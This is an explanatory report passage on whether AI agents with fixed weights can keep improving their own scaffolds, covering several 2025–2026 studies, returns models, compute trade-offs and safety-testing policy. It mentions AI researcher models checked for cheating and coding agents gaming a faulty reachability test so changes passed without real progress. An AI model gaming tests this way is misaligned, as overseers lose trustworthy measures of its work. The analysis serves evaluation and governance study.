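The formula caps cost at $10 and time at 300 seconds, and it halves the value of an attempt that runs out of time. The agent ran mainly on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used o3-mini for difficult reasoning. Fifteen rounds cost about $7,000.

On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agent's pass rate rose unevenly from 17% to 53%. It reached new best scores of 22% in round 3, 38% in round 4, 47% in round 9 and 53% in round 14, but fell to 27% in round 13. The best score therefore rose 21 points in the first four rounds and 15 in the next ten. By then the improver was much better at programming than the original, but new best scores were coming less often.

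Robeyns and colleagues hoped that as the agent got better at coding, it would also make better improvements, but they did not compare it with a fixed improver. A fixed copy of the original agent might have found many of the same changes, since several corrected obvious weaknesses. The original agent could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, which was slow, and it had five minutes per problem. Much of the early gain came from faster editing. The search seems to have ended near the score that human designers had already reached with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 53.6% on the full benchmark, although the tasks and helper models differed.

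The method gained little on competition maths and difficult science questions. The starting agent averaged 76% on the two sets, while o3-mini alone scored 87% and 79%. Robeyns and colleagues suspect that the scaffold's added reasoning steps interrupted a model that already reasoned well. They also found that later rounds kept producing variations on weak early ideas, so the outcome of a run depended heavily on how it began.

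*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) keeps an archive of coding agents instead of always building on the best one. It repeatedly selects an agent from the archive, has it modify its own code, tests the result and adds successful versions to the archive. A version that scores modestly can still lead to a better one many rounds later. The system is named after the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only when it can prove that the change is an improvement, but it relies on tests instead of proof. The agents cannot change the rules for selecting which agent to modify or for maintaining the archive.

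In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also tested the system on Polyglot, a set of coding tasks. Over 80 rounds, its score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. They note that another part of the improver stayed fixed. This step, written by people, analyses earlier results and generates the agent's instructions on what to change.

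Selecting agents by their coding scores assumes that the best coders are also the best improvers. A successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, is meant to avoid this assumption. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), it guides the search with a measure based on clades, each consisting of an agent and all its descendants. An agent can then rank highly because its descendants do well, even if its own score is ordinary.

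### Making the improvement procedure editable

Zhang and colleagues extended the Darwin Gödel Machine so that the agent could also rewrite the improvement procedure. Their "hyperagent" is a single program containing a task agent, which does the tasks, and a meta agent, which edits the whole program, including its own code. At the start, the task agent makes one call to a language model, and the meta agent has only a command line, a file editor and access to earlier results. The language model's weights and the rules for selecting parents never change.

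They ran each method five times for 100 rounds on two jobs. In the first, the agent read research papers and predicted whether a conference had accepted them. In the second, it wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. This training changes the robot's controller, not the language model. The search used a walking task, and the final test was to raise the robot's body as high as possible.

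The table gives median scores on the final tests, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Fixed meta agent | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) | 0.213 (0.180 to 0.348) |
| Editable meta agent, no archive | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.560) | 0.116 (0.0 to 0.348) |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by people to each job | 0.590 (0.570 to 0.650) | 0.348 (0.305 to 0.385) |
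| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590 to 0.750) | 0.372 (0.355 to 0.436) |

Hyperagents did significantly better than the same system with a fixed meta agent, a control that the earlier coding-agent experiment lacked. But the fixed meta agent was a very weak baseline. The starting agent scored zero on paper review because its answers were in the wrong format, and in most runs the fixed meta agent failed to correct the format in 100 rounds. Guessing between the two possible answers in the right format would score about 50% if accepted and rejected papers were equally common.

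The advantage over the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine was small and not statistically significant. Editing the meta agent seems to have usefully replaced work that people would otherwise have done for each job, but it didn't clearly produce a better improver than people could build.

Hyperagents showed no clear advantage over the older Darwin Gödel Machine in coding, where the older system needs no adaptation. Their score on the full Polyglot benchmark rose 18 points, from 8.4% to 26.7%, compared with a 17-point gain for the Darwin Gödel Machine.

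### Carrying improvers over to proof grading

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a meta agent that had improved on these jobs was better at improving task agents for a new one. The new task was to grade solutions to Olympiad-level maths problems, with grades from human experts as the standard. They held each meta agent fixed, let it produce 50 new versions of a task agent, chose the version that did best on validation tasks and measured its gain on test tasks. They call this gain imp@50, for "improvement at 50".

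| Carried over from the earlier jobs | Gain after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 (0.0 to 0.130) |
| Task agent only | 0.100 (0.0 to 0.560) |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 (0.550 to 0.660) |
| Both | 0.630 (0.540 to 0.630) |

The first and third rows come close to testing whether gains compound. Both start with the same task agent and run for the same number of rounds, so the difference between them comes from the meta agent. The later meta agent was far better at improving the task agent than the original.

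The size of the gain is harder to interpret. The starting agent again scored zero because of its answer format, so much of the gain may come from fixing the format alone. The interval for carrying over only the task agent, from 0.0 to 0.560, fits this explanation. It suggests that some of the five runs never produced usable answers, while at least one scored close to the other rows. Running the same number of rounds also doesn't guarantee equal compute, because a more elaborate meta agent can use many more tokens in each round.

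The later meta agents had acquired two useful features. One recorded scores across versions and calculated whether they were rising. The other kept notes for later rounds. In one note, the agent observed that version 55 was the most accurate paper reviewer but rejected too many papers, while version 64 was better balanced. It planned to combine them. These features would help on almost any job, but a human designer could have included them from the start. Meta-Harness, for instance, had already given its improver a similar record of earlier versions.

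In a longer experiment, the meta agent could keep changing during the grading task. After 200 rounds, runs that started with hyperagents from the earlier jobs had a median score of 0.640 (interval 0.550 to 0.720), which was not significantly different from the 0.610 (interval 0.510 to 0.680) for runs that started from scratch.

With only five runs per method, these results are consistent with a useful advantage, no advantage or a moderate disadvantage. Even a one-sided test of whether the carried-over hyperagents did better, using five pairs of runs, could give a p-value below 0.05 only if all five pairs favoured them, which happens by chance once in 32 times. A real but modest benefit could easily have gone undetected.

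The two experiments together suggest that earlier work gives hyperagents a head start more than it makes them improve faster. Hyperagents that had already spent 100 rounds on paper review and robot rewards reached 0.630 within 50 more rounds even with a fixed meta agent, and 0.640 after 200 more with an editable one. Agents that started from scratch eventually came within 0.03 of them and used fewer rounds in total.

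Zhang and colleagues then started the search from ProofAutoGrader, an existing human-designed grader, combined with a meta agent from the earlier jobs. The best result scored 0.700 on the test tasks, up from 0.670 for the original grader. Accuracy on the whole benchmark rose from 0.561 to 0.601, although that set includes tasks used in the search. The average size of the grading errors barely changed, from 0.178 to 0.175. The search slightly improved a good human design, but comparing the result with the unmodified grader doesn't show whether an improved meta agent helped more than the original meta agent would have.

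According to the paper, the experiments show useful improvements at both levels but do not establish "unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

### A library of reusable parts

Another way to make later rounds more productive is to save successful parts of a scaffold. Shi, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *PluginRSI*, build each scaffold from plugins, which are separate pieces of code with a standard way of connecting, and a workflow that decides when to use them. Each round has two stages:

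1. The improver changes one plugin at a time and tests each change on a small batch of tasks. Changes that raise the score go into a shared library.
2. The improver selects plugins from the library, revises the workflow and tests the new scaffold on all the validation tasks. The new scaffold replaces the old one if it scores higher.

The library grew from 75 plugins to 132 over 15 rounds. Shi and colleagues then restarted the search from the original scaffold but kept the larger library. After two rounds, the resulting scaffold solved 69% of 100 held-out SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 65% without the reused library. A search that continued from the improved scaffold reached 70% after three rounds.

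The difference of four tasks is too small to establish a benefit. If the two scaffolds had different results on 12 tasks, for example, the library would have done better on eight and worse on four, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 39% of the time. Another reason to doubt the benefit is that the held-out score fell by only two points, from 69% to 67%, when Shi and colleagues began the search with four basic plugins instead of 75.

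Even if the benefit is real, it's a limited form of compounding, because the model and procedure that proposed changes stayed fixed and only the library of parts grew. Those parts came from 15 rounds of work on other tasks from the same benchmark, so they may contain good methods for repairing this kind of software rather than a better way of finding improvements. A stronger test would apply the library to an unfamiliar kind of task and count the compute used to build the library.

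### Large first gains and small later ones

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CoEvoBench*, examined how gains are spread over a development run. They gave five leading models 24 hours to improve a small agent on software repair, command-line work and three kinds of tasks involving apps and services. These models, which the paper calls researchers, could retrain the agent's weights as well as change its scaffold, so the results are not purely about fixed weights.

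The first complete candidate typically accounted for about three quarters of a run's total gain. In 25 of the 28 runs that improved on the starting system and that Xiao and colleagues had reviewed for cheating, the first improvement was the largest. When a run produced five or more later candidates, those from the second half of this follow-up work were less than half as likely to set a new best score as those from the first half.

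New best scores become rarer as a run goes on, even if the quality of the candidates doesn't change. If k candidates are equally good apart from luck, the chance that the last one is the best is 1/k. To allow for this, Xiao and colleagues shuffled the order of the candidates within each run. The earlier candidates set new bests more often than in the shuffled runs, but the later ones did not. By the later stage, feedback from an improved system no longer produced detectable progress.

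The weak starting point explains some of this pattern. The main target was a 9-billion-parameter model without instruction training, in a minimal scaffold, and it initially solved between 0% and 2.5% of the tasks in each set. Simple repairs, such as making sure the scaffold could read its replies, could produce a large first gain.

Xiao and colleagues ran the original weights in the final scaffolds to separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of training. The table covers 53 submitted systems for which they found no cheating.

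| Tasks | Original system | New scaffold, original weights | New scaffold, submitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.4% | 12.8% | 18.8% |
| Command-line tasks | 2.5% | 16.3% | 17.6% |
| AppWorld | 0.0% | 21.8% | 25.9% |
| Telephone customer service | 0.6% | 43.5% | 45.1% |
| Tool use with memory | 1.8% | 4.0% | 14.1% |
| All systems | 1.2% | 16.9% | 21.8% |

Overall, the scaffold contributed about 16 points and retraining about 5. Some of the final systems kept their original weights, so their last two scores are the same. These figures split the total gain by source, but the findings about first and later candidates still combine both kinds of change.

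Changing both the weights and the scaffold also made it harder for gains to add up. In one AppWorld run, training helped the model solve five more tasks. After a change to the scaffold, the model solved four fewer tasks with the trained weights than with the original ones. Training again on records from the new scaffold restored a gain of four tasks.

GPT-6 Astra was the best researcher, partly because it abandoned approaches that failed. In a command-line run, it dropped training and worked on the scaffold after a comparison showed that training had lowered the score. Qwen3.8-max responded to a similar result by collecting more data and training again. But even Astra's progress slowed in its longest run, which had 16 candidates. Early gains came quickly, but only two candidates in the long final stretch set a new best.

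In *CoEvoBench*, each researcher was a strong but fixed improver working on a different, much weaker model, and it produced a large early gain followed by small ones. Because the researchers stayed the same, the paper does not test whether a better improver would speed up progress. To show that gains compound, an improver that can upgrade itself would have to beat these results under the same budget.

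*SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar slowdown in a system that also combines scaffold changes with retraining. The task was to assign Chinese criminal cases to one of 191 charges. Scaffold changes raised accuracy from 13.5% to 50.0% before progress stalled, and retraining then raised it to 70.1%. The final scaffold relied on a conventional text classifier, which has to learn from examples, so even the first gain did not come from prompts and ordinary code alone. The improver, Claude Sonnet 4.6, again stayed fixed. It decided when to switch to retraining, so further scaffold changes might have raised accuracy above 50.0%.

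### 123 rounds with a robot

Improvements can also pass every test and still not accumulate. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a system in which coding agents watched a simulated robot fail, changed its programs and installed new models to help it see and move. The main task was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge, which required about 15 steps. The robot never succeeded in 123 rounds over several weeks.

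People were not allowed to write code for the robot, but they could repair the scaffold around the coding agents, meaning the tests, the memory and the description of the robot's controls. They made 113 repairs, about two for every accepted change to the robot's skills. Progress therefore depended on constant human work, and the agents could not improve the scaffold, the part of the system that most often needed repair.

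Wang defines compounding more loosely than the test above does. He says improvements compound when accepted changes raise the expected success rate, so that each round starts from a better robot. The system did not meet even this looser definition on its main task.

His explanation begins with the chain of steps. If step j succeeds with probability p_j once the robot reaches it, the chance of completing a task of m steps is p₁ × p₂ × … × p_m. Raising p_j by Δp_j therefore raises the chance of completing the task by:

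ΔS = (chance of reaching step j) × Δp_j × (chance of completing every later step)

Suppose each of the 15 steps succeeds half the time, and a change raises the fifth step from 50% to 90%. The chance of completing the task rises by only about 0.002 percentage points. If the other 14 steps succeeded 90% of the time, the same change would add about 9 points. Later steps are also hard to test, because at a 50% success rate per step, only one attempt in 16 reaches the fifth. In practice, almost all the accepted changes concerned perception, which comes first. One improvement to the robot's grasp passed repeated tests on new scenes, but no task succeeded in the five rounds that followed.

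The agents also lacked a suitable way to fix some failures. The robot's vision models could find shelves but could not tell which one was on top. The agents tried to identify the top shelf with geometric rules, and one skill grew to about 3,000 lines of code with 33 adjustable thresholds. An existing vision-language model identified the top shelf correctly in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agents began to look for such models only after a person suggested it, and the robot's programs never called the models the agents installed.

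Faulty tests and records misled the agents further. One test treated every point within a sphere around the robot's arm as reachable. The agents learned to park the robot so that the target lay almost exactly on the sphere's surface, where the arm could not grasp it. The memory also listed some requests for new models as failed attempts, although nobody had looked for the models. After reading these records, the agents stopped requesting new models.

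A stronger improver would probably not have solved these problems by itself. People switched the agents from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra in round 76, and later raised Astra's reasoning effort, with no visible effect on the outcome. Wang describes one long run without a control group, which isn't enough to tell how much each problem mattered. Coding agents have an easier job, since a failed software test is easy to repeat and usually points more directly to its cause. But they have the same problem when their tests are weak, because an improver that learns from wrong test results can get better at passing the tests without getting better at the task.

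## How far could a system with fixed weights and limited compute go?

Searches for better scaffolds tend to find their largest gains early. How far they can go depends on how quickly later gains shrink and how much compute it takes to find and use them.

### Adding up the gains

Suppose the first round of improvement adds g points to a score, and each later round adds r times as much as the round before. After n rounds, the total gain is:

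g + gr + gr² + … + gr^(n−1) = g(1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

If r is below 1, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches g/(1 − r). With g = 10 and r = 0.25, the gains are 10, 2.5, 0.6 and so on, and the total approaches about 13.3 points. With r = 0.5, the limit is 20 points. At r = 1, every round adds another 10 points and the total has no limit. At r = 1.1, each gain is larger than the last, and ten rounds add 159 points. A percentage score can't exceed 100, so r can stay at 1 or above indefinitely only on a measure without a maximum.

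This is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data as a law. In *CoEvoBench*, the first complete candidate brought about three quarters of a run's gain, which is what r = 0.25 would give. But those runs included retraining, and one number isn't enough to establish that later gains shrink by a constant factor. When r is close to 1, small changes in it also move the limit a lot, from 100 points at r = 0.9 to 200 at r = 0.95, and a few noisy rounds would not be enough to distinguish those two values.

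The gain from each round can shrink towards zero while the total grows without limit. If round n adds 10/n points, the gains are 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 and so on. They total 29 points after 10 rounds, 52 after 100 and 75 after 1,000. Slowing progress therefore doesn't prove there is a ceiling, although with limited compute, whether there is one may matter little.

### The argument for a ceiling

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, give a formal argument about when repeated revision must level off. Let V be a measure of quality between 0 and 1, let z₀ be the first draft, and suppose that round t raises the expected quality by at least η_t. Then:

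η₁ + η₂ + η₃ + … ≤ 1 − V(z₀)

The gains from all rounds can't add up to more than the gap between the system's starting score and the maximum score. If the maximum is 1, a system that starts at 0.4 can gain at most 0.6 in total, so at most six rounds can add 0.1 each. In an endless series of rounds, the gains have to shrink towards zero.

The paper calls the wider result a stationarity dichotomy. If quality has a fixed maximum, the gains must shrink toward zero. If every round gains at least some fixed amount, quality must eventually pass any maximum. The second case can't happen while V is capped at 1, so it applies only to an uncapped measure. Some sequences of gains fit neither case. On an uncapped measure, for example, a gain of 10/n in round n shrinks toward zero, but quality still grows without limit.

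Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues then apply the argument to a model with fixed weights W and a scaffold it can rewrite. They make two assumptions:

- **A wider reach:** rewriting the scaffold can let the model reach results that it could not reach before.
- **An ultimate ceiling:** for given weights there is a best quality, V*(W), that no scaffold the model can build will exceed.

Under these assumptions, there is a limit to how far a system with fixed weights can improve, but its gains need not shrink steadily as it approaches that limit. In one example, a coding agent is stuck because one test passes and fails at random. The agent writes a small script that isolates the test and keeps the script for later rounds. It can then check repairs that it could not check before, so its stalled search may start making progress again without any change to the model.

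The first assumption is plausible, since a new tool often lets a model do something it could not do before. They have proposed, but not run, an experiment that would give one model four scaffolds: one without tools, one that lets it run tests, one that also lets it search the code, and one that lets it write and keep new tools. If the share of tasks solved at least once in many attempts didn't rise from each scaffold to the next, the assumption would fail for these scaffolds.

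The argument depends mostly on the second assumption. If given weights have a ceiling, then only new weights can raise it. The ceiling is also hard to define. A model that picks tokens at random has a tiny chance of writing almost any program, so with unlimited attempts and a perfect verifier it could in principle write nearly anything. A useful definition has to include a compute budget, so the ceiling depends on the budget as well as the weights. A scaffold can also bring in weights from elsewhere, as the robot's coding agents did when they installed vision models.

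Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also argue that choosing the best answer from several agents can't raise the ceiling above that of the best agent. This is true of a single task, but selection can raise the pass rate across many tasks. If one agent solves half the tasks in a benchmark and another solves the other half, a perfect selector solves all of them. The proof doesn't limit this pass rate because it takes each agent's best result on any task.

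### What a capped score can hide

A maximum of 1 may belong to the score and not to the ability. Chess players have ratings with no upper limit, and a player whose rating is d points above the opponent's has an expected score per game of:

1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Suppose a chess program gains 200 rating points in every round of improvement and always plays the same opponent.

| Round | Rating above opponent | Expected score | Gain in expected score (points) |
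|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 200 | 76% | 26 |
| 2 | 400 | 91% | 15 |
| 3 | 600 | 97% | 6 |
| 4 | 800 | 99% | 2 |

The program improves by the same amount every time, but the expected score seems to level off, as the theorem implies it must. A stronger opponent would make the progress visible again. Benchmarks have the same problem once scores approach 100%, as GPT-6 Astra's did on ARC-AGI-3.

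We can therefore conclude little from the theorem about open-ended ability. Ability could still level off, even on a measure with no maximum. To find out whether it does, researchers would have to keep adding harder tasks or use such a measure, for example the length of task that an agent can finish.

### Finding better changes

A search can also end because the model stops producing good ideas. *Think Once, Act Fast* (Lai, Li and Liu, 2026) tested how well three large models could write scaffolds for small, fast decision models, which choose from a list of possible actions. The large models wrote advice, as well as programs to record earlier moves and predict the effect of each action, while the decision models' weights stayed fixed.

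The table covers ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and BabyAI, in which an agent follows instructions on a grid. "Alone" means the large model chose the actions itself, and "as helper" means it wrote the scaffold for a decision model called StartLux-27B.

| Large model | ALFWorld, alone | ALFWorld, as helper | BabyAI, alone | BabyAI, as helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.6% | 55.0% | 99.3% | 50.7% |
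| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 80.7% | 86.4% | 72.7% | 65.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 82.9% | 84.3% | 78.7% | 64.0% |
| None (StartLux-27B by itself) | – | 45.7% | – | 36.0% |

Although GPT-6.1 Sol was the best at doing the tasks itself, it was the worst at helping other models do them. It never came first outright in any of the 18 comparisons, which covered three decision models on six sets of test tasks. Lai and colleagues conclude that stronger reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model better at developing scaffolds. One possible reason is that its advice suits stronger models better than small decision models. Whatever the cause, replacing the improver with a stronger model may not produce larger gains.

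Good changes also become harder to find once people have found the obvious ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples, because agents have so far mostly found the easy improvements. The same difficulty appeared in a METR test reported by The Decoder, although the test used code for training a small language model, not a scaffold. People had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. Six AI models started from a late version, with up to $10,000 of compute each, and made only small contributions. METR estimates, with great uncertainty, that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each further 1% of speed, so $10,000 would pay for about four such gains.

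A search can keep finding improvements and still reach a limit if they affect only part of the work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes this for the algorithms used in training. Suppose a job takes one hour of coding and one hour of experiments, and AI speeds up only the coding. If coding becomes ten times faster, the job takes 1.1 hours instead of 2. Even if coding becomes instant, the job still takes 1 hour, so the overall speed can at most double. The paper calls this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt. A better scaffold could produce one by removing every delay and formatting error while leaving the model's mistakes of judgement.

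### Checking smaller gains

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking whether a change worked takes few resources, such as in elicitation. Checking a new prompt takes some test runs, while checking a new model design can take a large training run.

But even cheap checks become expensive as gains shrink. If switching scaffolds changes a share c of outcomes, and the true difference in pass rate is d, a test that detects the difference four times in five needs roughly this many tasks:

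n ≈ 7.8 × c / d²

Because d is squared, halving the gain quadruples the number of tasks. The table applies this to the example with g = 10 and r = 0.5, using c = 0.14 from Liu and Han's comparison of scaffolds.

| Round | Gain (points) | Total gain (points) | Tasks needed | Tasks per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 110 | 11 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 440 | 88 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 1,760 | 700 |
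| 4 | 1.25 | 18.75 | 7,000 | 5,600 |

Both scaffolds have to attempt all 7,000 tasks, so testing one change in the fourth round takes 14,000 attempts, or $14,000 at $1 per attempt. A search may test dozens of changes before it finds a good one. Few benchmarks have 7,000 tasks. A search can accept changes on weaker evidence, but it will then keep many that scored higher only by chance.

Whether the search is worth its cost depends on how often people use the result. Lai and colleagues build this into their objective, the final success rate minus the total cost of development. Suppose a search costs $5,000 and raises the pass rate by 5 points. That produces five extra successes over 100 tasks, at $1,000 each, or 500 over 10,000 tasks, at $10 each. As the scaffold improved in their experiments, it needed the large model less often, which also spread the model's cost over more decisions.

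A scaffold that grows with every round can also fill the context window. If each round adds 500 tokens of instructions, 100 rounds add 50,000 tokens, which is more than a third of a 131,000-token window. Lai and colleagues avoid this by storing advice in a library and retrieving only the pieces that fit the current situation. If too many attempts in a row fail while a piece is in use, the system stops retrieving it until the large model revises it. Retrieving advice selectively saves space, but the model can now fail because the system retrieved the wrong advice.

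### Fewer copies or better ones

Compute spent on a scaffold can't be used to run more copies of the model. By the first estimate, LATS, the agent that searches through possible next steps, needs 80 times as much compute as a plain copy of the model. Hardware that can run 800 plain copies could then run only 10 with LATS. With its developers' corrected figure of 168 times, the same hardware could run fewer than five.

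If each plain copy solves a task with probability p and each scaffolded copy with probability q, the hardware solves 800p tasks without the scaffold in the time it takes to solve 10q with it. The scaffold solves more only if q is over 80 times p, which is impossible if p is above 1.25%. For a single important task, one scaffolded attempt should be compared with 80 separate plain attempts. If each plain attempt has a 5% chance of success, at least one succeeds 98% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸⁰). A scaffold that uses this much compute therefore makes most sense when plain attempts almost never succeed, or when there is no reliable way to identify the successful one.

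Cunningham and colleagues use a formula for AI research labour that allows a similar comparison. If K is the amount of inference compute and E is the model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the effective amount of labour is:

N = K × e^(γE)

The cited estimates of γ range from 0.15 to 0.3, so one more index point has the same effect as running 16% to 35% more copies. To make up for running 80 times fewer copies, a scaffold would have to raise the score by ln(80)/γ, or about 15 to 29 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the scaffold would have to match at least about 15 months of model progress. The estimate of γ is rough because it combines two studies of older models on different tasks.

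Some scaffolds avoid the trade-off. Shah and Kathrotia built one a part at a time, and it solved more tasks than the original scaffold with about 40% of the tokens. Hardware that could run 800 tasks with the original could therefore run nearly 2,000 with the new one. Such savings are easiest when the original scaffold wastes tokens.

### Could AI research speed itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether better AI now speeds up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or more training compute. Besides scaffolds, their model includes training algorithms, researchers, data and compute. Its main loop involves training new models, so the weights change.

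They measure the strength of the feedback as an elasticity, the percentage change in the rate of new algorithmic improvements when the efficiency of existing algorithms rises by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, efficiency grows by a larger percentage each year. If it is exactly 1, the percentage stays the same, and if it is below 1, the percentage shrinks. Even then, efficiency can keep rising, whereas the total gain has a limit when r is below 1.

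In their calibration, progress accelerates on its own if:

(return to research) × (extra research effort per index point) × 6.5 > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year, so the return is about 1. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 index points. One index point must therefore add at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

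To estimate the actual figure, they start from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. They assume there was no benefit at the time of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 16 index points earlier, which gives 4^(1/16) = 1.09, or 9% per point. This is below the threshold, and they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. METR's own survey of technical workers found 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would give only about 4% per point. But 9% is an average over a period in which AI became much more useful for research, so the current figure could be higher.

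The threshold is just as uncertain. In one estimate they list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold each year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7%, below the 9% estimate. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models grew 100-fold in six months.

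In a July note for METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration very loose. They find no overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks and say that a long, rapid acceleration remains possible. Neither the 9% nor the 15% applies directly to fixed weights, because a scaffold search lacks the step in which better algorithms train a better model. Without that step, its feedback would probably be weaker.

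### Consequences for limits on training compute

Some proposals for governing AI focus on large training runs because few organisations can afford them. The compute used to train GPT-4 cost an estimated $30 million to $90 million. By tracking who has access to large numbers of AI chips, authorities could identify such runs and regulate them. Davidson and colleagues point out that this system would miss cheap improvements made after training, which far more people can afford.

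Suppose a rule covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If a technique improves performance on some task as much as five times the training compute would, a model trained with 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP can match one trained with 10²⁵ FLOP on that task without coming under the rule. The gain may be much smaller on other tasks, since many techniques help with only one kind of work.

Many of these techniques need more inference compute, which still restricts large-scale use. If an answer costs 10 cents, using 80 times the compute raises the price to $8, and a million answers cost $8 million instead of $100,000. The techniques therefore weaken a limit on training compute most for harms that need only one success, such as finding a single serious software flaw. Someone who wants thousands of capable agents still needs a lot of hardware, which authorities could also monitor. This argument doesn't cover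 every technique, since GPT-6 Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 run cost less than its run in the Standard harness.

### Consequences for safety tests

If later scaffolds can make a released model more capable, a test before release gives only a lower bound on what it can do. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available techniques and adding a safety buffer, so that protective measures begin before the model reaches the level of ability testers consider dangerous.

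Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, a model passed a task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and met a danger threshold if it passed half the tasks. The low 10% bar allowed for the possibility that someone would try again after a failure.

Choosing the size of a buffer is hard. In the returns model, if the last round of elicitation gained 5 points and r is 0.5, all later rounds together can add at most 5 more. If r is 0.8, they can add up to 20. Testers rarely have enough rounds to estimate r, and a new kind of technique may not follow the earlier pattern at all. For example, switching the harness added at least 36 points to GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. A buffer large enough to cover every such surprise would restrict many harmless models.

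Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (version 3.4, July 2026), Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (version 3.1, April 2026) and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (version 2, April 2025). They report that developers already test models with strong scaffolds, and that the frameworks describe later gains from scaffolds as an unsolved problem. But new assessments mostly follow training events, such as a finished round of fine-tuning or a large increase in effective compute, so a much better scaffold could appear between assessments without triggering a new one.

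They propose that auditors also watch for scaffolds that extend themselves, for instance by writing new tools. Current test software records only part of the information auditors would need for this. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source framework for running tests, describes the scaffold in files that auditors can compare between versions, but it doesn't record whether an agent extended its own abilities during a task.

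Their proposal would produce false alarms, because a scaffold can grow without getting better. Developers and customers also change scaffolds constantly, so a full assessment after every change is impractical. It would take less work to rerun a fixed set of tests for dangerous abilities at regular intervals, using the best scaffolds that have appeared since the last assessment.

How a developer can use the results depends on how it released the model. Davidson and colleagues suggest that if customers reach the model through the developer's servers, the developer can monitor its use, limit how often people call it and remove risky features. This could justify a smaller buffer. A developer that has published the weights can do none of this to copies that other people run, so its buffer has to allow for every scaffold that anyone may build later.
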